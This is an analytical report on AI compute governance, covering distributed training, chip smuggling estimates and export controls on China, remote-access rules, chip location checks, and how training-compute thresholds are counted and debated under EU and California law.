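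Epoch AI thinks the technical problems are solvable and mainly doubts that these projects can gather enough chips. To gauge how large the projects might become, it looks at two other networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, could have performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed, about as much as training GPT-4 took. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money could buy an AI site capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP training run.

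Both comparisons are generous, because Folding@home gave its volunteers separate calculations that needed little communication, and Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train a neural network. They indicate how much hardware people might contribute, especially if paid, but not how well it would work for training. Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, but will probably not catch up with the frontier this decade. Even at the top of that range, they would use only about five times as much computing power as Grok 4's training did, and the frontier has recently grown by that much each year.

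Reinforcement learning, now a common later stage of training, could help projects that train models over the internet. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts is a form of inference, so machines can do it separately with little communication. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way with the help of more than 800 machines, but it went back to a centralised setup for the larger INTELLECT-3.

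Epoch AI's forecast matters most for policies aimed at the most capable models, and is less reassuring for a government that wants to enforce a fixed compute limit. A training run that used slightly more than twice as much compute as Covenant-72B would exceed 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow anyone.

The forecast also assumes that frontier companies won't use the internet for training, because their own data centres are more efficient. A company might reconsider if a government banned the work it wanted to do in those data centres. It could then buy the hardware itself instead of attracting volunteers, so the size of past volunteer networks is a poor guide to what it could achieve.

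### From finding sites to accounting for chips

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a May 2026 modelling study by Robi Rahman of MIRI, finds that a company could train above existing legal thresholds on dispersed hardware, at extra cost. This result depends on extrapolating well beyond the scales anyone has tested. A public run with several hundred copies of a large model, compared with a single-site run on the same data, would show whether the losses from drift between the copies grow as expected.

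Rahman concludes that the strongest answers are tracking chips, protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, and inspecting suspected sites at short notice. This shifts much of the government's work from looking for buildings to accounting for chips. Splitting a training run among small sites may hide it from satellites, but distributed training is less efficient, so it requires even more chips than training at a single site. A complete registry would show those chips as missing, wherever they were.

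A dispersed project also needs more workers to install and maintain its equipment, so it has more potential whistleblowers. Inspectors who found one site might learn enough to trace the others. Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to work much better against private groups than against states, since one country's programme can't easily reach people who work on another government's secret project.

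Today's public projects would be easier to stop than a secret one because a government would know which companies to approach. Pluralis runs the service that controls which machines may join its network, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates to the model through storage from the American company Cloudflare.

A developer could also rent its small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but that accuracy falls when a customer divides the work among several providers. Each provider sees only part of the run, so providers would have to combine their records to see its full size.

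Chips that securely counted their own operations would make the location of a training run less important. Nvidia's H100s already have operation counters, but Nvidia designed them to help find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

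## Can chips be kept from particular buyers?

A government may know how many chips exist and still fail to keep them from a particular buyer. The main test so far is the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips from China. Chinese companies have since gained the use of foreign chips by smuggling them, buying chip models that Washington allows, and renting time on chips in other countries. Smuggling is the best evidence of how well a government can enforce a ban, because smugglers get around a ban that is in force. Washington chose to allow the licensed sales, and for most of this period its rules did not cover renting.

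### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules and grants licences under them. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of chips above set performance limits. A year later it extended the rules to chips that designers such as Nvidia had engineered to fall just below those limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. BIS also began to require licences for sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. It restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

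A company based in Singapore or Malaysia could still buy the chips without a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences worldwide, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. By July 2025 the Commerce Department had drafted a narrower rule for Malaysia and Thailand, according to Shilov's *US reportedly plans to curb sales of AI GPUs*. BIS took sixteen months to issue one.

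Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. The rule also restricts renting chips to Chinese companies on a large scale.

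The government changed its policy on some weaker chips several times. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is much faster.

### Two estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median equals about a third of China's AI compute, 3% of the world's, and roughly two weeks of worldwide shipments at the late-2025 rate. If the top of the interval is right, most of China's AI compute was smuggled. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

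Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One starts from diversion, the movement of legally sold chips to a barred buyer. Epoch AI collected indictments and investigative reports from 2024 and 2025 that cover about 157,000 diverted or missing chips (282,000 H100-equivalents). It lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and shipments that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

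A rough version of the calculation shows which assumption matters most. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about 252,000 of the 282,000. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro shipments reached China, and anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the midpoints reduces the total to about 191,000. Epoch AI's median assumptions are that 80% of what is reported is accurate and that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, so:

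191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number, gives a median of 530,000 for this method. Its detection rate ranges from 10% to 80%. The rough calculation gives 1.5 million at 10% and 190,000 at 80%, close to the ends of the simulation's interval (1.6 million and 180,000), so nearly all the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling escapes notice. Epoch AI chose its median detection rate partly by looking at the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which are sensible comparisons but not evidence about chips. Epoch AI also gives the upper limit of the detection rate as 60% in a note, which would raise the low end of the estimate.

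The other method uses evidence from the market inside China. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and journalists can find them. In the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors claiming to have the chips, and the *New York Times* reported nearly 100 shops claiming the same. One dealer described a single order for 2,000 chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

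The estimate is weakest on sales per dealer. Epoch AI follows an earlier study in using a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. At those rates, 75 dealers would sell between about 15,000 and 900,000 chips a year.

The two methods agree fairly well but aren't fully independent. Both depend heavily on investigative journalism, and several cases appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch AI averaged random draws from each, which produces a narrower interval than either method alone. That is reasonable only if the methods tend to go wrong for different reasons.

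Earlier estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used that figure as the starting point for an estimate of 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. Epoch AI compares the medians:

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2025 |
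|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 136,000 | 216,000 | 103,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumes smugglers handled newer ones. It estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200. Agreement among the three groups is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for the resale market.

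Random audits would be more useful than more indictments, which would add to the known cases without showing what share of all cases they represent. Inspectors could visit a random sample of overseas buyers, compare the chips delivered with the chips present, and estimate how many go missing without guessing a detection rate.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Epoch AI converts that sum into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, enough for four simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP on the earlier assumptions. In the indictment, prosecutors specifically allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the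 servers ordered by one front company went there.

The public learned of the case through the indictment, but BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before. Officials may therefore know of other cases that are missing from outside estimates.

Suspicion about Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, rests partly on a mismatch between its chip imports and the equipment counted at its sites. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A chip registry would make this comparison routine. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't show where the chips went, and the size of Megaspeed's purchases is also unclear. Bloomberg reported at least $4.6 billion, but two senators have cited reports of nearly $12 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Elizabeth Warren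 Takes Aim at NVIDIA Chief*.

American officials opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. BIS did not add the company to its Entity List, a blacklist that requires a licence for nearly all American exports to listed companies, until November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred.

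No charges or court filings against Megaspeed were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, although its prime minister says the chips never entered the country, as reported in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

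The blacklisting followed a scandal over a personal relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and a former Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. He told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips (Global Times, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026). He had long said there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. But Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had acknowledged under oath, in a closed interview two days before the hearing, that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). Meeks's account doesn't identify Megaspeed as the route.

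Whatever investigators conclude about Megaspeed, the case supports the argument that a concentrated industry makes it easy to cut off a buyer. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed within about a month of the request for records. But officials had been investigating since the year before, and Megaspeed had kept buying in the meantime.

### Sales that Washington approved

The US government authorised the largest potential flow of foreign chips into China. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies applied to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's roughly comparable MI325X. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Tencent received approval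 for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. Both companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military.

The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so the approved chips equal roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is a third more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. The 3.4 million requested would exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute Chinese companies had, including rented capacity.

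Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the released records are labeled "Approved, not shipped". In July 2026 a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since said it stopped them. Under strict conditions, exporters had to have the chips tested in an American laboratory and could send China no more than half as many as they sold at home, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). China can also turn chips away, as it did when it restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its own restriction on the chip in 2025.

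These approvals are evidence that the United States may choose not to withhold H200s, not that it was unable to. Officials normally refused such licences until January 2026, when BIS told them to judge each application separately. A policy that depends on excluding a buyer for ten years would have to survive several such changes. The H20 alone went from legal to restricted and back within about a year and a half.

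### Renting chips abroad

Exclusion should be easier when chips are rented rather than sold, because a data-centre operator can end a customer's access immediately, while a government can't switch off a smuggled chip. The customer keeps no hardware but may keep a trained model, so the operator has to act before the training run finishes.

The operator also has to know who the customer is. A Chinese company can rent through a foreign subsidiary or a reseller, and cloud companies have been reluctant to disclose how much they supply to China. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end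 of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate was already above a third, so even the current level is uncertain.

For most of this time, renting was legal. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules don't apply to the service of providing computing capacity, as The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The November 2026 rule narrows that exemption. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the score the export rules use to rate chips. That is the capacity of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

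On the earlier assumptions, 750 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, more than twice what MIRI's draft treaty would allow for any training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 43 data centres just below BIS's limit. BIS adds together the capacity of sites networked to work as a unit, so a developer who joined all 43 for one run would probably exceed the limit. The rule therefore restricts large-scale use but not smaller customers.

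BIS has tried to deal with hidden customers by making suppliers responsible for identifying them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers a customer who trains models on behalf of a Chinese company. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. This gives suppliers a strong reason to ask, though a front company can still lie.

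Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve overseas capacity before the rule arrived, according to a Reuters story cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. A customer who already had 32,000 H100s could complete the 10^26 FLOP run in that time.

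The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access. Congress has not given it those powers, and a court might find that existing law doesn't cover a foreign company selling a computing service.

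### Checking where chips are

Location checks could help enforce the rules on where chips go. One proposed method measures how long messages take to travel. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore received such a reply, the chip could not be in mainland China, unless someone had copied the key. A slow reply is less informative, because network delays can make a nearby chip seem distant.

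Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Reuters reports that the company offered this to customers as an option and opposed bills that would make such checks compulsory. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's closed interview in Congress, Nvidia said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. US authorities have also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments.

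The law did not require location checks as of early December 2026. The Chip Security Act was among several export-control bills that Congress might add to its annual defence legislation. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had successfully lobbied to remove such provisions from the previous year's bill and that she was working to pass them this time.

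If Nvidia or the government required chips to reply regularly to location checks, inspectors would notice a case like Megaspeed sooner. If thousands of chips stopped replying, inspectors would know which buyer to visit, although this wouldn't prove smuggling, since chips also break or sit in storage. Chips already in China would be unaffected unless their owners installed the software. Location checks also can't detect renting, because a chip in Johor sends the same reply whoever is using it.

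### What would count as success

The controls have failed if their aim was to keep every advanced chip out of China. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. On the earlier assumptions, 300 H100s could perform about 9 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, nearly twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The United States would have to stop almost every smuggler to prevent purchases of that size.

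The controls have done better at making chips scarcer and more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices are 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. If smuggling were easy, competition among dealers would keep resale prices close to the manufacturer's, so the premium suggests that the controls restrict supply. A large company could still afford the premium. At those prices, the 32,000 H100s in the 10^26 FLOP example would cost between $1.6 billion and $2.2 billion instead of $1.1 billion.

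For Chinese buyers, finding enough chips is probably a greater obstacle than paying for them. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips legally, about five times the median estimate of what smugglers delivered in two years. Applicants may have asked for more than they expected to sell, but the difference is large enough to suggest that smuggling met only a small part of Chinese demand. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. The controls and heavier spending by American companies each account for part of that gap, but nobody has established how much.

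Renting may have weakened the controls more than smuggling did. ChinaTalk estimated that China's compute included about a million H100-equivalents abroad, compared with 452,000 smuggled. Both numbers are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the government had left the largest gap open. The rule of November 2026 is the first real test of whether it can close that gap. The share of Johor's capacity that Chinese companies lease after February 2027 would be an early sign of whether the rule works, provided they don't rent under other names.

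The smuggling record is more worrying for a treaty like MIRI's, which would need to account for nearly every chip. The median estimate of smuggled compute is four times what the largest known training run would need over 90 days, although it is spread among many buyers. But the United States has been trying to keep chips from China without China's help. Chinese dealers can sell smuggled chips legally, and Beijing has no reason to tell American investigators who bought them. If China joined a treaty, its police could shut down the dealers and trace the buyers. Working together, the two governments could probably keep chips from private companies better than the smuggling record suggests, but that record offers little reassurance about a government that decides to cheat.

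## Do operation counts and chip counts measure what matters?

Export rules, training limits and a treaty's inventory of chips all depend on numbers. Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on quantifiability, meaning it can be measured and checked. But a measurable, checkable quantity can still be the wrong one to regulate if it is a poor guide to what a model can do or how dangerous it is. Developers can measure their own training compute closely enough for most legal purposes, but outsiders often can't check the figure, and researchers disagree about how good a guide it is.

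### What goes into a training total

The formulas for counting operations are simple, but a developer first has to decide which operations belong in the total. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for counting all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

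| Activity | Part of the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Initial training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model from which the new one learns | No |
| Training reward models, which score the new model's answers | No |
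| Safety tests and exploratory research | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. Suppose a developer has a model write ten answers, keeps the best one and trains a model of the same size on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. For every token it keeps, the developer spends 20 operations per parameter on generation and six on training, 26 in total. If the data were publicly accessible, only the six training operations would count, although the model would be the same.

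Reinforcement learning also involves generating many attempts, and the Commission's general rule appears to count the compute this uses. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only the initial training run. They argue that research linking compute to performance uses that figure, and that measuring every modified version of a model would be impractical. They also note that later training usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Those percentages date from before large-scale reinforcement learning became common, so leaving out later training could now miss much more compute. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, includes reinforcement learning in the total, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

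Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, can leave far more compute out of the count. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B wrote a trillion tokens of private training data for a model with 40 billion parameters. Writing the data would take about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP and training on it another 2.4 × 10^23, so the new model's total would be about a tenth of the EU threshold. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train the parent wouldn't count. This exception has a practical justification, because a developer who distills another company's model may have no way to find out how much compute training that model took. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation as one way to get comparable capabilities while staying below a threshold.

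The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its number format. On the earlier assumptions, 16,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days with 16-bit numbers, or about 10^26 with 8-bit numbers. California's threshold is 10^26, so the cluster would roughly reach it only with 8-bit numbers. The score in American export rules adjusts for number format, so an H100 scores about the same either way.

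Smaller ambiguities in counting operations matter less. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and frontier training compute grows by that much in about two months if it increases fivefold a year. Repeating calculations to save memory can add two operations to the usual six for each parameter and token. A developer who starts from hardware records may have to subtract these extra operations, but they add only about a third to the total.

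It is also unclear who should be responsible for the total when another company modifies a finished model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the modifier takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more compute than the Act's threshold to modify the model without taking on those duties. Under SB 53, the total includes both the original training and later modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

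None of these totals include the compute used to run the finished model. Ord objects that if a legislature included this compute, whether a model exceeded the threshold would depend on how someone used it. The same downloaded weights could be above the threshold for a company that ran long calculations on every task and below it for everyone else, so the developer couldn't work out the total before release.

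### What outsiders can check

A developer can calculate a training run's total operations from its own records, but the public often has almost no information from which to estimate them. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would have used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth slowed sharply or companies completed larger runs without disclosing enough for an estimate, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

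Outsiders can measure a closed model's abilities much more easily than the number of operations used to train it, because anyone with access to the model can test it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI describes as an aggregate measure of what language models can do. Such test results don't reveal how many operations went into training the model.

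Analysts even disagree about whether any model has crossed a legal threshold. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says in an article on SB 53 that no current model reaches the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and that current training runs fall several orders of magnitude short of it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used five times the threshold. Even if that estimate is too high, the claim about several orders of magnitude is wrong, because Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was already within a factor of three of the threshold according to Meta's published figures.

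Regulators can demand information that the public lacks. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching, or expecting to reach, the EU threshold, and must include its estimate and method, according to PPC Land. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The penalty gives developers a reason to report honestly, but the Commission still starts from the developer's own estimate.

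Heim and Koessler note that cloud companies can verify how much compute a customer used without seeing its data or model design. However, the customer may have used much of that compute for something other than training the model. If a company's rented chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 operations and half went to exploratory research, the total counted under EU rules would be 7.5 × 10^24, below the threshold. Hardware records give an upper limit on a run's compute, so an inspector can use them to prove that a company stayed below a threshold, but to prove that it went over, the inspector must also know which jobs contributed to the model.

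### What each threshold triggers

Governments have mostly attached reporting, testing and security duties to these thresholds, so crossing one doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, set the same general threshold as California's law but imposed different duties.

| Law | Threshold | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | Developers notified the government, reported how they protected the weights and shared safety test results |
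| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developers notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developers report serious safety incidents; those with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks |

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists the additional duties for large developers. Because a revenue test determines which developers count as large, a small company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP has fewer duties than a large company with an identical model.

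Some well-known models are above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations but below California's threshold of 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B is one, and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, is another if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

The EU uses compute together with other criteria. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. It makes exceptions for narrow models, so one that only transcribes speech would not qualify even at 10^24 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above that level can contest the classification.

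### Whether operations track danger

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number of operations to be a good guide. At the time, Hooker led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, which based its policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on her essay.

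Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from about 39% to 77%. Hooker attributes such gains to better data and training methods, and notes that people can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or documents to consult. Someone could supply sensitive biological data this way without adding any training operations.

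Hooker's comparisons of model size are weaker evidence than they look, because a model's size is a poor guide to its training compute. The Commission's guidelines give examples of one model with 600 million parameters and another with 3.8 billion. The smaller one took about 1.7 times as much compute to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens rather than 3.3 trillion. A small model that beats a large one may have used less training compute, but comparing their sizes doesn't establish that.

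Hooker's criticism of the thresholds is stronger. Scaling laws can't reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous skill, which is what a regulator needs to know. Some skills, such as writing code, have improved fairly predictably with compute, but others have improved erratically. She found no published justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than another number. The American order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. At least one model exceeded it sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

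Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors, which tends to make it more capable and therefore riskier, but each link is imperfect. They defend compute thresholds as a first filter that identifies models for closer examination. Tests of a model's abilities should then determine which safeguards it needs. They argue that Hooker overlooks this function and misrepresents some existing rules. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage approach.

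Compute is useful as a filter partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so a threshold exempts most small companies. The EU uses a similar filter for online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society.

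This defence works for harmless models above the threshold, since a developer can test them and show that they need no special safeguards, but it is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach the second stage. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Under a rule based only on compute, such a model would receive closer scrutiny only if its training compute crossed the threshold, regardless of what attacks it could build. The Commission's power to designate models helps only if officials learn of the danger some other way.

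Governments could measure how often a compute threshold fails as a filter by testing random samples of models above and below it for the same dangerous abilities. The tests would give each model the tools and extra computing time a determined user would have. If many of the dangerous models fell below the threshold, it would be a poor filter, even if every model above it deserved attention.

Hooker proposes replacing fixed thresholds with an index that combines compute with other measures. Regulators would examine the highest-ranking 5% to 10% of models each year, which would keep the number manageable. But they would examine the same share however many models were dangerous, and a developer might not know before training whether its model would be included.

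A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have crossed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have crossed 10^26. The growing workload for regulators is a reason to raise thresholds, but the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling, which is a reason to lower them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends including a way to update any threshold. Goodwin (2025) notes that California's technology department must advise the legislature each year on whether to change the law's definitions, but the decision remains with the legislature.

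### Chips designed to fit a limit

Export controls have a similar problem with chip specifications. The American rules of October 2022 covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing only the connection, which it did in the A800 and H800. A year later the government dropped the connection test and relied on arithmetic performance, including performance relative to chip size. Nvidia then designed the H20 to pass the new test.

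| Chip for China | What Nvidia reduced | What Nvidia kept |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | Connection speed, from the A100's 600 gigabytes a second to 400 | The A100's arithmetic speed |
| H800 | Connection speed, from the H100's 900 gigabytes a second to 400 | The H100's speed at AI arithmetic |
| H20 | Arithmetic speed, to about 15% of the H100's | Fast connections, and more memory than the standard H100 |

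The first limit did little to prevent training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s by arranging the work so that the slower connections mattered less. The second limit hindered the training of large models much more, since it takes nearly seven H20s to match one H100 at arithmetic. But it left Chinese companies with a good chip for running models.

### Why speed misstates a chip's value for inference

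To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, and this can take much longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a model's parameters take up 70 gigabytes at 8-bit precision and one person is using it. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes a second, so it needs at least 17.5 milliseconds per token. The H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it needs at least 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about half a millisecond on the H20. The H20 is faster for this job, even though its arithmetic is slower. When many people use the model at once, the chip can read the parameters once for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more.

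Memory matters even more for AI agents, which must keep track of what they have done over long tasks with many steps. SemiAnalysis explains that these long histories strain a chip's memory and that operators have to move stored data efficiently between machines. An operator with fast processors but slow links or too little memory may serve fewer agents than the processors' rated speed suggests.

Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to account for these differences. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each involves 262,000 tokens of stored history and about 1,000 new ones. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to Epoch AI's sales data. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing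 power could therefore support about 77% more agent work than a year before.

Most of this difference came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the findings, says they provided 73% of agent capacity but only 50% of computing power. Per unit of computing power, they therefore provided about 2.7 times as much agent capacity as the rest of the world's chips. This means a country's share of H100-equivalents can misstate its share of inference capacity. A country with few Blackwells, for example, may have less capacity for agents than its total computing power implies.

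The index measures potential, and real systems can fall well short of it. When Epoch AI checked it against the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 (one of the newest Blackwells) achieved about half the predicted output. The gap between the two growth rates may also shrink. By the index, the GB300 has eight times the capacity of the H200, but Nvidia's next chip will have only about 2.2 times that of the GB300.

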